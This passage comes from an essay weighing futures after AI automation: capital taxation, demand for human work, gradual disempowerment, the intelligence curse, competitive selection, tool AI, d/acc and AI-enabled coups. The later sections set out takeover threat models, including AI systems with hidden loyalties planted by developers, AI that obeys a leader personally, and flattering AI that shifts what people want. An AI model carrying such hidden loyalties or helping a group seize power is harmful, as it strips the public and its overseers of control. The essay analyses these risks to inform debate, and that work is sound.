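In the economy that stops at K = 169, suppose the 0.14 hurdle consists of 0.10 for depreciation and 0.04 for the return savers require. Under a 20 per cent tax on capital income after depreciation, machines must earn 0.05 after depreciation for savers to keep 0.04, so the hurdle rises to 0.15. Capital would settle at about 68, and wages would fall by almost a third. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be about 12 per cent poorer than without the tax. Their share of income after depreciation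 would still rise from a third to just over half, because owners would lose about 60 per cent of their income.

So the same tax could make an economy more equal and its workers poorer. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this is partly why the two sides disagree, since Albrecht is concerned about how much workers have, and Trammell and Patel about how far they fall behind the owners. The result also depends on savers refusing to accept less than 0.04. If they would save anyway, from habit or because they enjoy being rich, the owners would bear most of the tax.

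The objection is weaker in an economy where capital never stops accumulating. Suppose the hurdle there is 0.09, with 0.04 of it going to savers. The same 20 per cent tax raises the hurdle to 0.10, still below 0.1225, so capital keeps growing, but more slowly. Stopping that growth would take a tax of about 45 per cent. Capital income in this economy also grows faster than wages, so a fixed share of it would eventually be worth more to workers than the wages they lost. Albrecht's warning therefore matters most during the transition, while most people still live on their wages.

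Other taxes avoid some of these problems. In January Trammell and Patel added that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving, since it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. But it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. Taxing land and minerals wouldn't drive anything abroad, but it can't raise more than they earn.

They particularly favor taxing large inheritances. Around half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live to spend, so the tax would do less to discourage saving. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich might no longer die.

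In the June interview, Trammell also distinguished what a government taxes from what it hands out. For example, it could tax consumption and use the money to buy shares for everyone. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) likewise treats raising revenue and sharing the gains as separate questions. Citizens who own shares don't need a new vote each year to keep their income, whereas people living on government payments might.

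### Would people still pay for people?

Even if machines could make everything, people might still want to buy some things from other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1 per cent do now, and that people found new kinds of work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects people to keep wanting human lovers, artists and podcasters. Trammell and Patel assume that envy would survive in a world of plenty, so Thompson thinks they should allow that more attractive human desires could survive too.

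The farming example is weaker than it looks, because the displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. The argument about human company doesn't depend on such jobs existing. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects richer customers to spend a growing share of their money on goods whose value depends on the person behind them. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print, and they valued a unique print much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. Learning that there would be 500 copies greatly lowered the price of the human print but didn't change the price of the AI one. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist. Imas's examples include performers and doctors who deliver a machine's diagnosis, but he says economists lack the data to predict how many jobs would keep their value this way.

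Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Suppose that satisfaction depends on the amount K of machine-made goods and the amount L of human work:

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can add up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. As people get more of either, each extra unit adds less satisfaction, so its price falls. If the amount of human work stays at one unit, it receives 9 per cent of all spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52 per cent when there are five, and 99 per cent when there are ten. Its share rises because extra machine-made goods become worth almost nothing while human work stays just as scarce.

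Trammell still thinks this outcome probably won't happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. Nobody else can make it, but rivals offered more kinds of drink. Superintelligent machines would presumably invent new products much faster than people have.

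Enjoying human work also takes time, so as machine-made alternatives improve, an evening with a human performer means giving up something better. Some people would already choose a driverless taxi over a free ride with a human driver. Trammell cites one study of the recent American economy in which richer households spent a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income still fell, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

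Imas asks how spending and jobs would shift as AI makes existing goods cheap, while Trammell asks where labour's share of income would end up after machines have kept inventing for a very long time. People could have decades of well-paid work before that share dwindled. Even a large share for labour would leave incomes unequal if a few famous entertainers collected most of it.

The preferences of the richest people also matter more as they get richer. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires fighting instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth invested in Meta, which is building data centres. If people who prefer investing to spending save the most, they will own more and more of the economy, and their preferences will determine what it produces. Trammell thinks that two people competing to own the most capital could, in principle, push capital's share to nearly 100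 per cent. Imas replies that tycoons have usually wanted their neighbours' admiration, and so have bought things and built libraries.

### What permanence would take

Inequality could be permanent without endless accumulation, since owners could keep their position even if capital's share settled at 80 per cent. Most people's pay would have to stay too low for anyone to overtake the owners by saving, which rules out a large, widely shared market for human work. The owners' own saving and returns would have to at least match everyone else's in every generation. Courts and governments would also have to keep enforcing human property claims, which Thompson and Mowshowitz both doubt would happen if AI became so powerful.

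For wealth to stay concentrated, the owners' families would also have to keep it. Great fortunes shrank in the past because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Patel adds that, until index funds appeared, even careful heirs had no easy way to make a fortune grow as fast as the whole economy. Machine-run trusts and much longer lives could remove these obstacles, so past losses are a poor guide to whether future fortunes would last.

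The absence of lasting redistribution is the hardest of these conditions to count on, because even a small tax could prevent permanent concentration if it lasted. Suppose all fortunes grow at the same rate, and a government takes 2 per cent of everyone's wealth each year and shares it equally. A family that starts a thousand times richer than average would be about 133 times richer after a century, and only 4 per cent richer after five centuries. But if the family's investments earned two percentage points a year more than everyone else's, the tax would do little more than keep the gap from growing. That is why unequal returns matter so much to Trammell and Patel's case, and why wider access to good investments would make a modest tax far more effective.

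They think a democracy would find redistribution easier after full automation than before it. High incomes would no longer be needed to motivate people to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. L Rudolf L is less hopeful about the politics. Modern states have treated their citizens well partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and machines would remove both needs. If that is right, voters would have the best chance of establishing a lasting tax while the state still depended on their work.

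## Would any humans stay in control, owners included?

Citizens might lose control of a state that no longer needed their work, and the people who own the machines could similarly lose control of them. Technofeudalism in the ownership sense assumes that owners will keep giving the orders, as feudal lords did. But medieval lords led soldiers, judged disputes and managed estates, while owners in a fully automated economy might have no role beyond ownership.

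Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans of every class could lose control. AI would replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state until people had little influence over any of them, and no machine would need to seize power for this to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a humanity that stays numerous and prosperous but no longer influences where civilisation is going. By its definition, this disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

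### Institutions that need people

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies pay good wages because they need staff, and states build schools because educated citizens produce more. Cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive, because a group whose beliefs led it to starve could not pass them on. AI would weaken all of these pressures.

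David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained the political part to Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview. Like L Rudolf L, he thinks modern states have treated people well because they needed them, and he adds that countries that gave people a say had an advantage over their rivals. Once states no longer need their citizens, the citizens become a burden. Voters might keep electing politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop those politicians from keeping the promise.

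Duvenaud also expects protest to become harder for governments to tolerate. Today most people have jobs to go to, so they can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population were free all day, he thinks a state that allowed today's level of protest would collapse. Citizens might also become less tolerant of each other, because when everyone lives on payments from a fixed budget, a neighbour who argues successfully for a larger share leaves less for everyone else.

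Economic need can't be the whole explanation of democracy. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most of its adults couldn't read. Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. But the argument only requires economic need to be one of democracy's main supports.

Losses in one area can also cause losses in the others. Companies that have replaced their staff with AI pay a larger share of taxes, so governments listen to them more and make replacing staff easier. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may lead them to see the change as normal. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by 10 points out of 100 in each of the three areas, and each point lost in one area takes away a quarter of a point in each of the others. The loss then settles at 20 points in every area. If each point lost takes away 0.4 of a point in each of the others, the loss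 settles at 50. At half a point, the losses keep growing until no influence is left.

Humans could begin to lose control before AI does whole jobs by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values while humans still have jobs.

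### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument from the history of oil-funded states. A government that gets its money from oil has little reason to educate people or help them start businesses. They expect governments and companies that get their money from AI to lose these incentives too. Parents may always prefer human teachers, they say, but someone has to be willing to fund the schools.

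The evidence about oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine start with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has about $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where nearly three quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals produce no income, and the country has been through terrible wars, so it is a poor test of how resource income affects a government.

They also cite a better comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's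 Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the countries where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty, but this record makes that hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that an autocrat with advanced AI would share that fear, because surveillance could detect a rebellion early and autonomous drones could defeat it. They think democracy offers better protection. In a 2019 study they cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen.

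Drago and Laine say we'll know the intelligence curse is taking hold when rich countries' revenues start to look like those of resource states. This is a weak signal, because governments that depend on resources to a similar degree have treated their people very differently. By Drago and Laine's own figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of Congo's.

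Dependence on a resource can also be a result of bad government. Suppose two states each collect $1,000 a head from oil. One also collects $4,000 a head in taxes from a thriving economy, while the other has ruined its economy and collects only $250 in taxes. Oil provides 20 per cent of the first state's revenue and 80 per cent of the second's, even though they have the same oil revenue per head. A study that compared dependence with poverty would attribute to oil some of the harm that the government did.

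The record suggests that resource income removes one reason for governments to look after people, and that what happens next depends heavily on the institutions already in place. That should partly reassure established democracies, but Norway still needed its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers after it found oil, and no oil state has been able to do without workers entirely. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI use now, while governments still have reasons to care about the people who would benefit.

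### Owners who missed the new wealth

Governments might neglect people who own nothing, but owners could lose out too. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. Owners can also lose their position without losing any money. If landlords begin with a fifth of national income and their rents stay the same while the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, their share will fall below 3 per cent within a century.

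However, the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people who could own property and keep their profits. A machine can't keep what it earns unless the law or its owner lets it. Investors who buy shares in AI companies are therefore in a better position than landlords who owned no factories. The people most like the aristocrats would be those whose wealth is in businesses that AI makes obsolete. Some aristocrats did very well, such as the Grosvenors, whose fields became some of the most expensive streets in London.

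Duvenaud's other example is the monarchy. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends it. People could likewise end up as figureheads of an economy they don't understand. But the way English kings lost power resembles a violent takeover at least as much as a gradual loss of control. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up power more peacefully with those examples in mind.

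Even people who own the right shares need somebody to enforce their claim. Property already depends on the state, but someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage. Without wages, that person could be left with nothing. Duvenaud imagines a small group of "legacy humans" who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's but produce nothing and don't decide how it runs. He isn't sure they would lose their property, since keeping them alive would take few resources. He expects a long and comfortable period, until growth makes land or energy scarce. Then a family living on an acre might look selfish, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving.

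Machine-run companies would still need contracts to trade with each other, which would give them a reason to defend property law. But a legal system can protect some owners and not others. Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s, while other landowners kept their own land and bought much of what he had seized. Human shareholders could lose their property in the same way, while the law continued to protect everyone the economy still needed.

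### When competition chooses

If competition is why owners can't simply order their machines to put people first, the future could be determined without anyone wanting it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This differs from the determinism of Barnett and colleagues, who expect people to adopt full automation because it serves them. In an evolutionary future, what people want affects the outcome only if it helps them compete successfully. Such a future need not be bad, since the definition covers only how it comes about.

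Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and Stone Age peoples had no way to organize together to prevent this.

Selection of this kind decides outcomes when some groups grow or conquer faster than others, their practices spread with them, nobody can stop them, and conditions stay stable long enough. If a group that reinvests everything started with 1 per cent of the economy and grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else, it would take over 900 years to reach 99 per cent. At 10 per cent a year faster, it would take less than a century.

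Selection seems weak today partly because technology changes before any one way of life can outcompete the others. People in rich countries also live far above subsistence, so they can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi warns that both conditions may be temporary. If technological progress stalls, one set of practices could remain the most competitive indefinitely. If wealth reaches a limit and population keeps growing, people may be left with only enough to subsist.

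Competition could also change what the competitors value. An owner could copy digital minds and modify them to work harder, and the versions that worked best would multiply. Eventually the minds making the decisions might want things that nobody wanted at the start. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gave an early warning about this, describing scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything worth caring about.

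Selection doesn't always favour harsh societies. Drago and Laine cite work by McInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could have it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantry armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Industrial technology also rewarded countries with educated and fairly free populations. The worry is that AI, like bronze, will concentrate power in a small elite.

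*The Choice Transition*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, places the same question in a longer history. Physics, biological evolution and early cultural evolution shaped the world without foresight. People can foresee some consequences, care somewhat about the distant future and coordinate to some extent, but not well enough to choose where the world is going. A choice transition would happen if some person, group or coalition became good enough at all three to control which new forces shape the world. That actor could be a dictator or an AI, but also a well-informed democracy.

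Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such a transition is very likely at some point, while Assadi regards the question as open. AI could help people foresee problems and make agreements, but it could also make competitive selection harsher. Today a company can follow its owners' values and survive because its rivals can't easily expand to take its customers, and because they also have owners and employees with consciences. Rivals run by AI might have neither limit.

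### What could end the contest

Assadi identifies three conditions under which humanity might escape selection. A world government could ban practices that succeed in competition but nobody wants. Strong agreements could do the same without a single ruler. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors.

If competition would decide the future whenever none of these conditions arises, the chance that it will decide the future is at least the chance that none of them arises. Suppose you give a world government a 30 per cent chance, strong agreements 30 per cent if there is no world government, and easy defence 30 per cent if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. To get this minimum below 1 per cent, you would have to raise each of the three estimates to almost 80 per cent. Assadi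 argues that few people have good grounds for that much confidence.

A world government could form by consent or by conquest. Britain grew from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent during its industrial revolution, and a similar jump could take the United States or China from around 15 per cent to nearly all of it. But no state has ever ruled the world, and one that did would have to last to determine the long-run future. It would also leave the choice of that future to whoever ran it, which might be very few people or an AI.

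Agreements would give more people a say in the choice. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and watched each other for cheating. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. States find it harder to agree about power because nobody can force them to keep a promise and each side may need to hide its real strength.

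Repeated dealings make cheating less attractive, but only if the other side can retaliate. Suppose two rivals each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. The rivalry has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year. If both keep holding back, each gains 30 in total on average. If one races and the other responds by racing from then on, the first gains 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, an average total of 14. But if racing also had a 50 per cent chance of producing an irreversible lead, and so a gain of 5 every year, its average total would rise to 32. An agreement on AI would therefore be hardest to keep when the leader might win for good.

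AI could help by checking compliance or by letting a government prove a fact without revealing its secrets. Drago and Laine doubt that this technology, or the institutions to use it, will arrive before AI starts replacing workers.

If defence were easy, a community could keep an inefficient way of life. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it influence far beyond its wealth. But defence protects only what a community already has. If others expand into unclaimed resources, such as those in space, the community could remain unconquered and still have almost no influence on the future as a whole.

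### Would the owners see it coming?

In rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI could strip most people of influence but doubts that the owners would lose theirs. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If machines do earn wages, people could make more machines until those wages barely covered running costs, or tax the wages at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and Davidson thinks there are few enough of them that they could agree to stop. He puts the disempowerment of everyone, with reliable AI, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

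Defenders of the gradual argument reply that a person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. Officials and citizens would have good reason to resist that, so they are likely to insist on systems loyal to the state. But those systems might serve the state's interests in ways that no president or voter can change. Davidson asks why such systems would not pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people, or why officials would not correct them in time. That is a fair question about a country with a good constitution, but many states' official goals are vague or ignored.

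Warnings also help only people who want to act on them. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power even if machines would control everything afterwards, and rivals might then feel forced to do the same. Davidson himself develops the strongest version of this, imagining about 20 leading AI companies and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. Owners who hand more control to machines get ahead of those who don't, adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and dismiss truthful advisers as biased. The cautious owners keep their money but become a shrinking minority. This scenario requires AI to stay mildly unreliable for many years, which Davidson doubts because millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem.

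He also thinks people could respond to a gradual loss as it happens. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. People can see that they have lost a job or a vote, but culture shapes the preferences they use to judge culture itself. If AI changed what people want, they might never feel a loss. Davidson answers that people with money will still decide which culture succeeds, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. But anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already sway political arguments on X. People's limited time may be better protection. If a small share of the world's AI could make films and arguments that are about as engaging as possible, supporters of human control would not need to outspend their opponents.

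Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. People form unions, riot and vote, and English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may organise better. If resistance wins back half a point for every point lost in the earlier example with half a point of spillover, the losses stop at 20 points instead of continuing until nothing is left. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

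This is a good reason not to expect a smooth decline, but people could still lose. The machine-breakers failed to keep power looms out of the mills. Advanced AI would also give governments better tools against rebellion, and a region that protected its workers would still have to compete with regions that didn't. Resistance is most likely to work while strikes still cost employers money.

Other critics think the gradual scenarios are too optimistic about the present. Kulveit and co-authors assume that today's institutions broadly serve human preferences. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes elections that continue for decades while representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend, and attributes the decline in people's abilities to reliance on AI. That decline may already have begun. The share of American adults at the lowest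 levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities who disagreed with economic elites or organised interests generally lost. Ordinary Americans still had public schools, pensions and rising life expectancy throughout those years. If their votes did little to secure these things, the fact that employers and the state needed ordinary people may have done more. In that case, the end of that need would be even more serious than Kulveit and co-authors suggest.

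## Which other futures are realistic?

Technofeudalism and gradual disempowerment both depend on conditions that may not hold, so the future could turn out differently, but that doesn't show that any particular alternative could happen. People can easily imagine a world where machines do all the work and everyone shares the wealth, but explaining how to get there or what would keep it going is much harder.

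A future counts as realistic here if it passes three tests:

1. People could reach it from the present by steps that somebody has a reason to take.
2. It holds up against competitors. Countries or companies that reject its rules don't soon outgrow or conquer the ones that keep them.
3. It doesn't depend on an ability that we have good reason to think nobody can have.

The third test rules out less than one might expect, because "nobody can do this yet" is a poor guide to what is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, lists recent feats of AI such as moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the test does rule out any plan that relies on recalling a published AI model, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. It also rules out a perfect scanner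 for dangerous AI, because mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can correctly decide how every program will behave.

### Full automation with shared income

In the most hopeful version of full automation, governments still answer to voters, and the public receives a large part of what the machines produce. Nobody needs a job to live well. Some people work anyway, because they enjoy it or because customers want a human.

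In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests one way to share the gains from AI. A government could tax AI companies, put part of the money into a fund that owns shares in them, and pay everyone dividends. Aguirre would also make companies pay royalties to the people whose work trained the models. He opposes building AGI and proposes these measures for a world without it, but a share fund would work the same way after full automation. Royalties might not work, because developers can increasingly train models on data that models generate.

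If capital receives 80 per cent of national income and the fund owns a quarter of all capital, 20 per cent of national income reaches people as equal dividends. With an average income of $80,000 a head, that is $16,000 each. If automation made the economy five times as large, the same fund would pay everyone $80,000. A public stake too small to replace wages today could therefore provide an ample income later, if governments buy the shares before investors expect that growth and bid up the price.

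Each step has a precedent. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and Norway's oil fund is far larger than Alaska's. Competition is a harder problem, because a rival country that gave its people nothing could invest more and grow faster. A fund that buys shares abroad, as Norway's does, would let citizens profit from the rival's growth, but only while the rival respects foreigners' property rights.

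This future would end if governments stopped answering to people they no longer needed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median AI expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. That is a high risk for something so serious, but the forecast also implies that most large democracies would probably survive at least the early years of rapid progress.

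### Powerful tools without AGI

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed researchers and entrepreneurs for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, and wrote two scenarios for AI up to 2035. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements". In one, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful "tool AI" that has little ability to act on its own.

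Aguirre, who contributed to that scenario, defines tool AI more precisely. An AI system can be autonomous, general or highly capable. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties and, with great care, systems with two. He would ban full AGI, which has all three, until its developers can guarantee that it is safe. Tool AI isn't harmless, but he compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

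In this world, biologists and doctors use very capable software but still direct the research, so cures arrive later than they might have, which Aguirre calls "a real cost". He still expects AI to displace a great many workers over the years, and thinks governments would probably need to provide a basic income or basic assets. The companies that own the best tools would still be powerful, so he wants public and non-profit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

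Tool AI has become harder to achieve since Aguirre wrote in 2025. He described people as closely involved in what most AI systems did, which was fair at the time. Today's agents carry out long tasks with much less supervision, and companies are making a lot of money from them. Tool AI would now require companies to withdraw or restrict successful products and to stop before the next step.

Governments may be willing to force AI companies to accept limits. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But Americans could still use them, and the suspension didn't stop anyone from building stronger models. Tool AI needs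 a limit that also applies in the country imposing it.

Whether that limit could survive competition depends on what rivals believe about each other. Aguirre argues that a race to AGI only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first", so no government that understood the danger would want to win. Suppose controlling superintelligent AI is worth 10 to a country, living under a rival that controls it is worth −50, losing control of it is worth −100 to everyone, and a world without it is worth 0. Suppose also that whoever builds it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping control.

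If the rival holds back, racing is worth −45 on average and holding back is worth 0. If the rival races, holding back is worth −75, while racing with an even chance of getting there first is worth −60. So each side does best by copying the other. An agreement could last if each side can see that the other is keeping it, but it would collapse quickly if either suspected cheating. A government more than 91 per cent sure of keeping control would race whatever the other side did, so confident leaders threaten this future even if their confidence is misplaced.

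Aguirre also wants developers to guarantee how their systems will behave, ideally with mathematical proofs. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI has become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. The theorem about scanning arbitrary programs doesn't rule this out, because engineers can design a program and its proof together. Specifying what to prove is harder. Engineers can write "a human can switch this off" as a precise condition on software, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this assistant never manipulates its user".

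A future limited to tool AI could end because somebody builds AGI in secret, or because people combine enough tools to get the equivalent. People could also end it deliberately. Aguirre recommends waiting to build AGI until it is safe, and argues that almost everyone would still be alive to benefit. That leaves out people who will die in the meantime of diseases that AGI might have cured.

### Decentralised and defence-first development

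The other Foresight scenario is d/acc, which stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea and contributed to the scenario. Its supporters want rapid progress, especially in technologies that protect people or help them cooperate, such as vaccines, secure software and better ways to make group decisions. In this scenario, many communities, companies and countries would have capable AI, and none could dictate to the rest. People would live very differently from place to place.

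Computing has decentralised before. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who disliked IBM's giant machines and wanted small, cheap computers that anyone could own. Their movement led to the personal computer. AI, by contrast, has been moving into ever larger data centres.

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford AI work that only the richest companies can pay for now. In a contest such as cyber-defence, though, both sides may need the newest systems. Decentralisation therefore looks realistic in medicine and education, where a weaker AI can be good enough, and doubtful in contests where the side with the strongest AI wins.

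Cheap AI also gives more people dangerous abilities. Suppose 1,000 groups could use AI to attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 10 per cent. If there were 100,000 such groups and nothing else changed, a catastrophe within the year would be almost certain. Defences would have to stop 99 of every 100 otherwise successful attacks to bring the risk back to 10 per cent.

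Defenders may be able to keep up with attacks on software, because one patch can protect every computer that installs it. Engineered diseases are harder, because people can't be protected as quickly. The hardest problem for d/acc is therefore whether defenders can keep up, though it passes the first and third tests fairly easily. A single successful attack might end it, because frightened people may accept a much more centralised world.

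### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a less dramatic future. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In this future, today's institutions would still hold power and most people would still have jobs, although the jobs would change a great deal.

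Their main claim is that it takes a long time to use a technology well. In July 2026 Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades, according to Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, because so many things have to go right before a better model changes the economy. In the interview, the host, Yascha Mounk, recalled that in 2017 a now-famous Silicon Valley figure pointed at a field and told him robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

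Electricity is a good precedent. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories saw large productivity gains only around the 1920s, after owners rebuilt them to run on many small motors instead of one big engine.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd finds that AI's abilities grew much faster than most forecasters expected, but that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but the last year before explosive economic growth might look the same, so the evidence can't settle the dispute.

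The two sides disagree mostly about whether better AI removes the obstacles to its own use. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent can learn a company's software, rewrite it and train the staff. It can't change a law, take legal responsibility for a mistake or make patients trust it. If law, liability and trust are the main obstacles, adoption will stay slow however good the models get.

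The obstacles are weakest in AI research. A handful of companies do it, almost entirely on computers, and they don't need anyone's permission to use their own models. Hospitals could take thirty years to adopt AI while AI companies took three, and hospitals might then face AI far more capable than they had planned for. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes two relevant ones. In June 2026 they argued that AI won't replace software engineers, and in August that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The first claim is much bolder than the second, which leaves open the possibility that agents will be able to do this research later.

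Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes its subject as the "medium-term future" of AI. For that period, their view passes the tests well because it needs no unusual steps or new abilities. Competition rewards firms that adopt AI faster, but it also did so with electricity, which still spread slowly. Their view is incomplete as a long-run future because it doesn't describe where a slow transformation leads. The essay *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

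### Rule by one state, company or small group

Technofeudal owners would hold power through property and the law. A small group could instead use AI to take power directly. Coups have always needed many people, and some of them refuse. Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power in August 1991 failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought described three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

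Each of these could follow from ordinary decisions. A government that automates its army to save money and lives creates the first danger without intending to. Keeping the best models secret for safety reasons creates the third. The researcher in *All Watched Over* worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", partly because few parties can afford ever larger systems, and partly because people may use the risks of AI to argue that the "good guys" must be in charge. He doesn't think it is inevitable, since people and legislators can still decide how much safety or efficiency to give up for freedom.

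Life under such rulers could be comfortable or terrible, depending on what they wanted. AI's largest effect may be on how long they stay in power. Suppose that in each decade a free country has a 10 per cent chance of falling under such a group, and a ruling group has a 10 per cent chance of losing power. In the very long run, the country would be under such rule half the time. If AI police and soldiers cut the chance of losing power to 1 per cent and changed nothing else, the share would rise to 91 per cent, so preventing coups would matter more.

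This future passes all three tests uncomfortably well within one country. A dictatorship is less likely to fall behind if its economy doesn't need free and educated workers. Ruling the whole world is much harder, because the group would have to overcome states with nuclear weapons or persuade them to give in.

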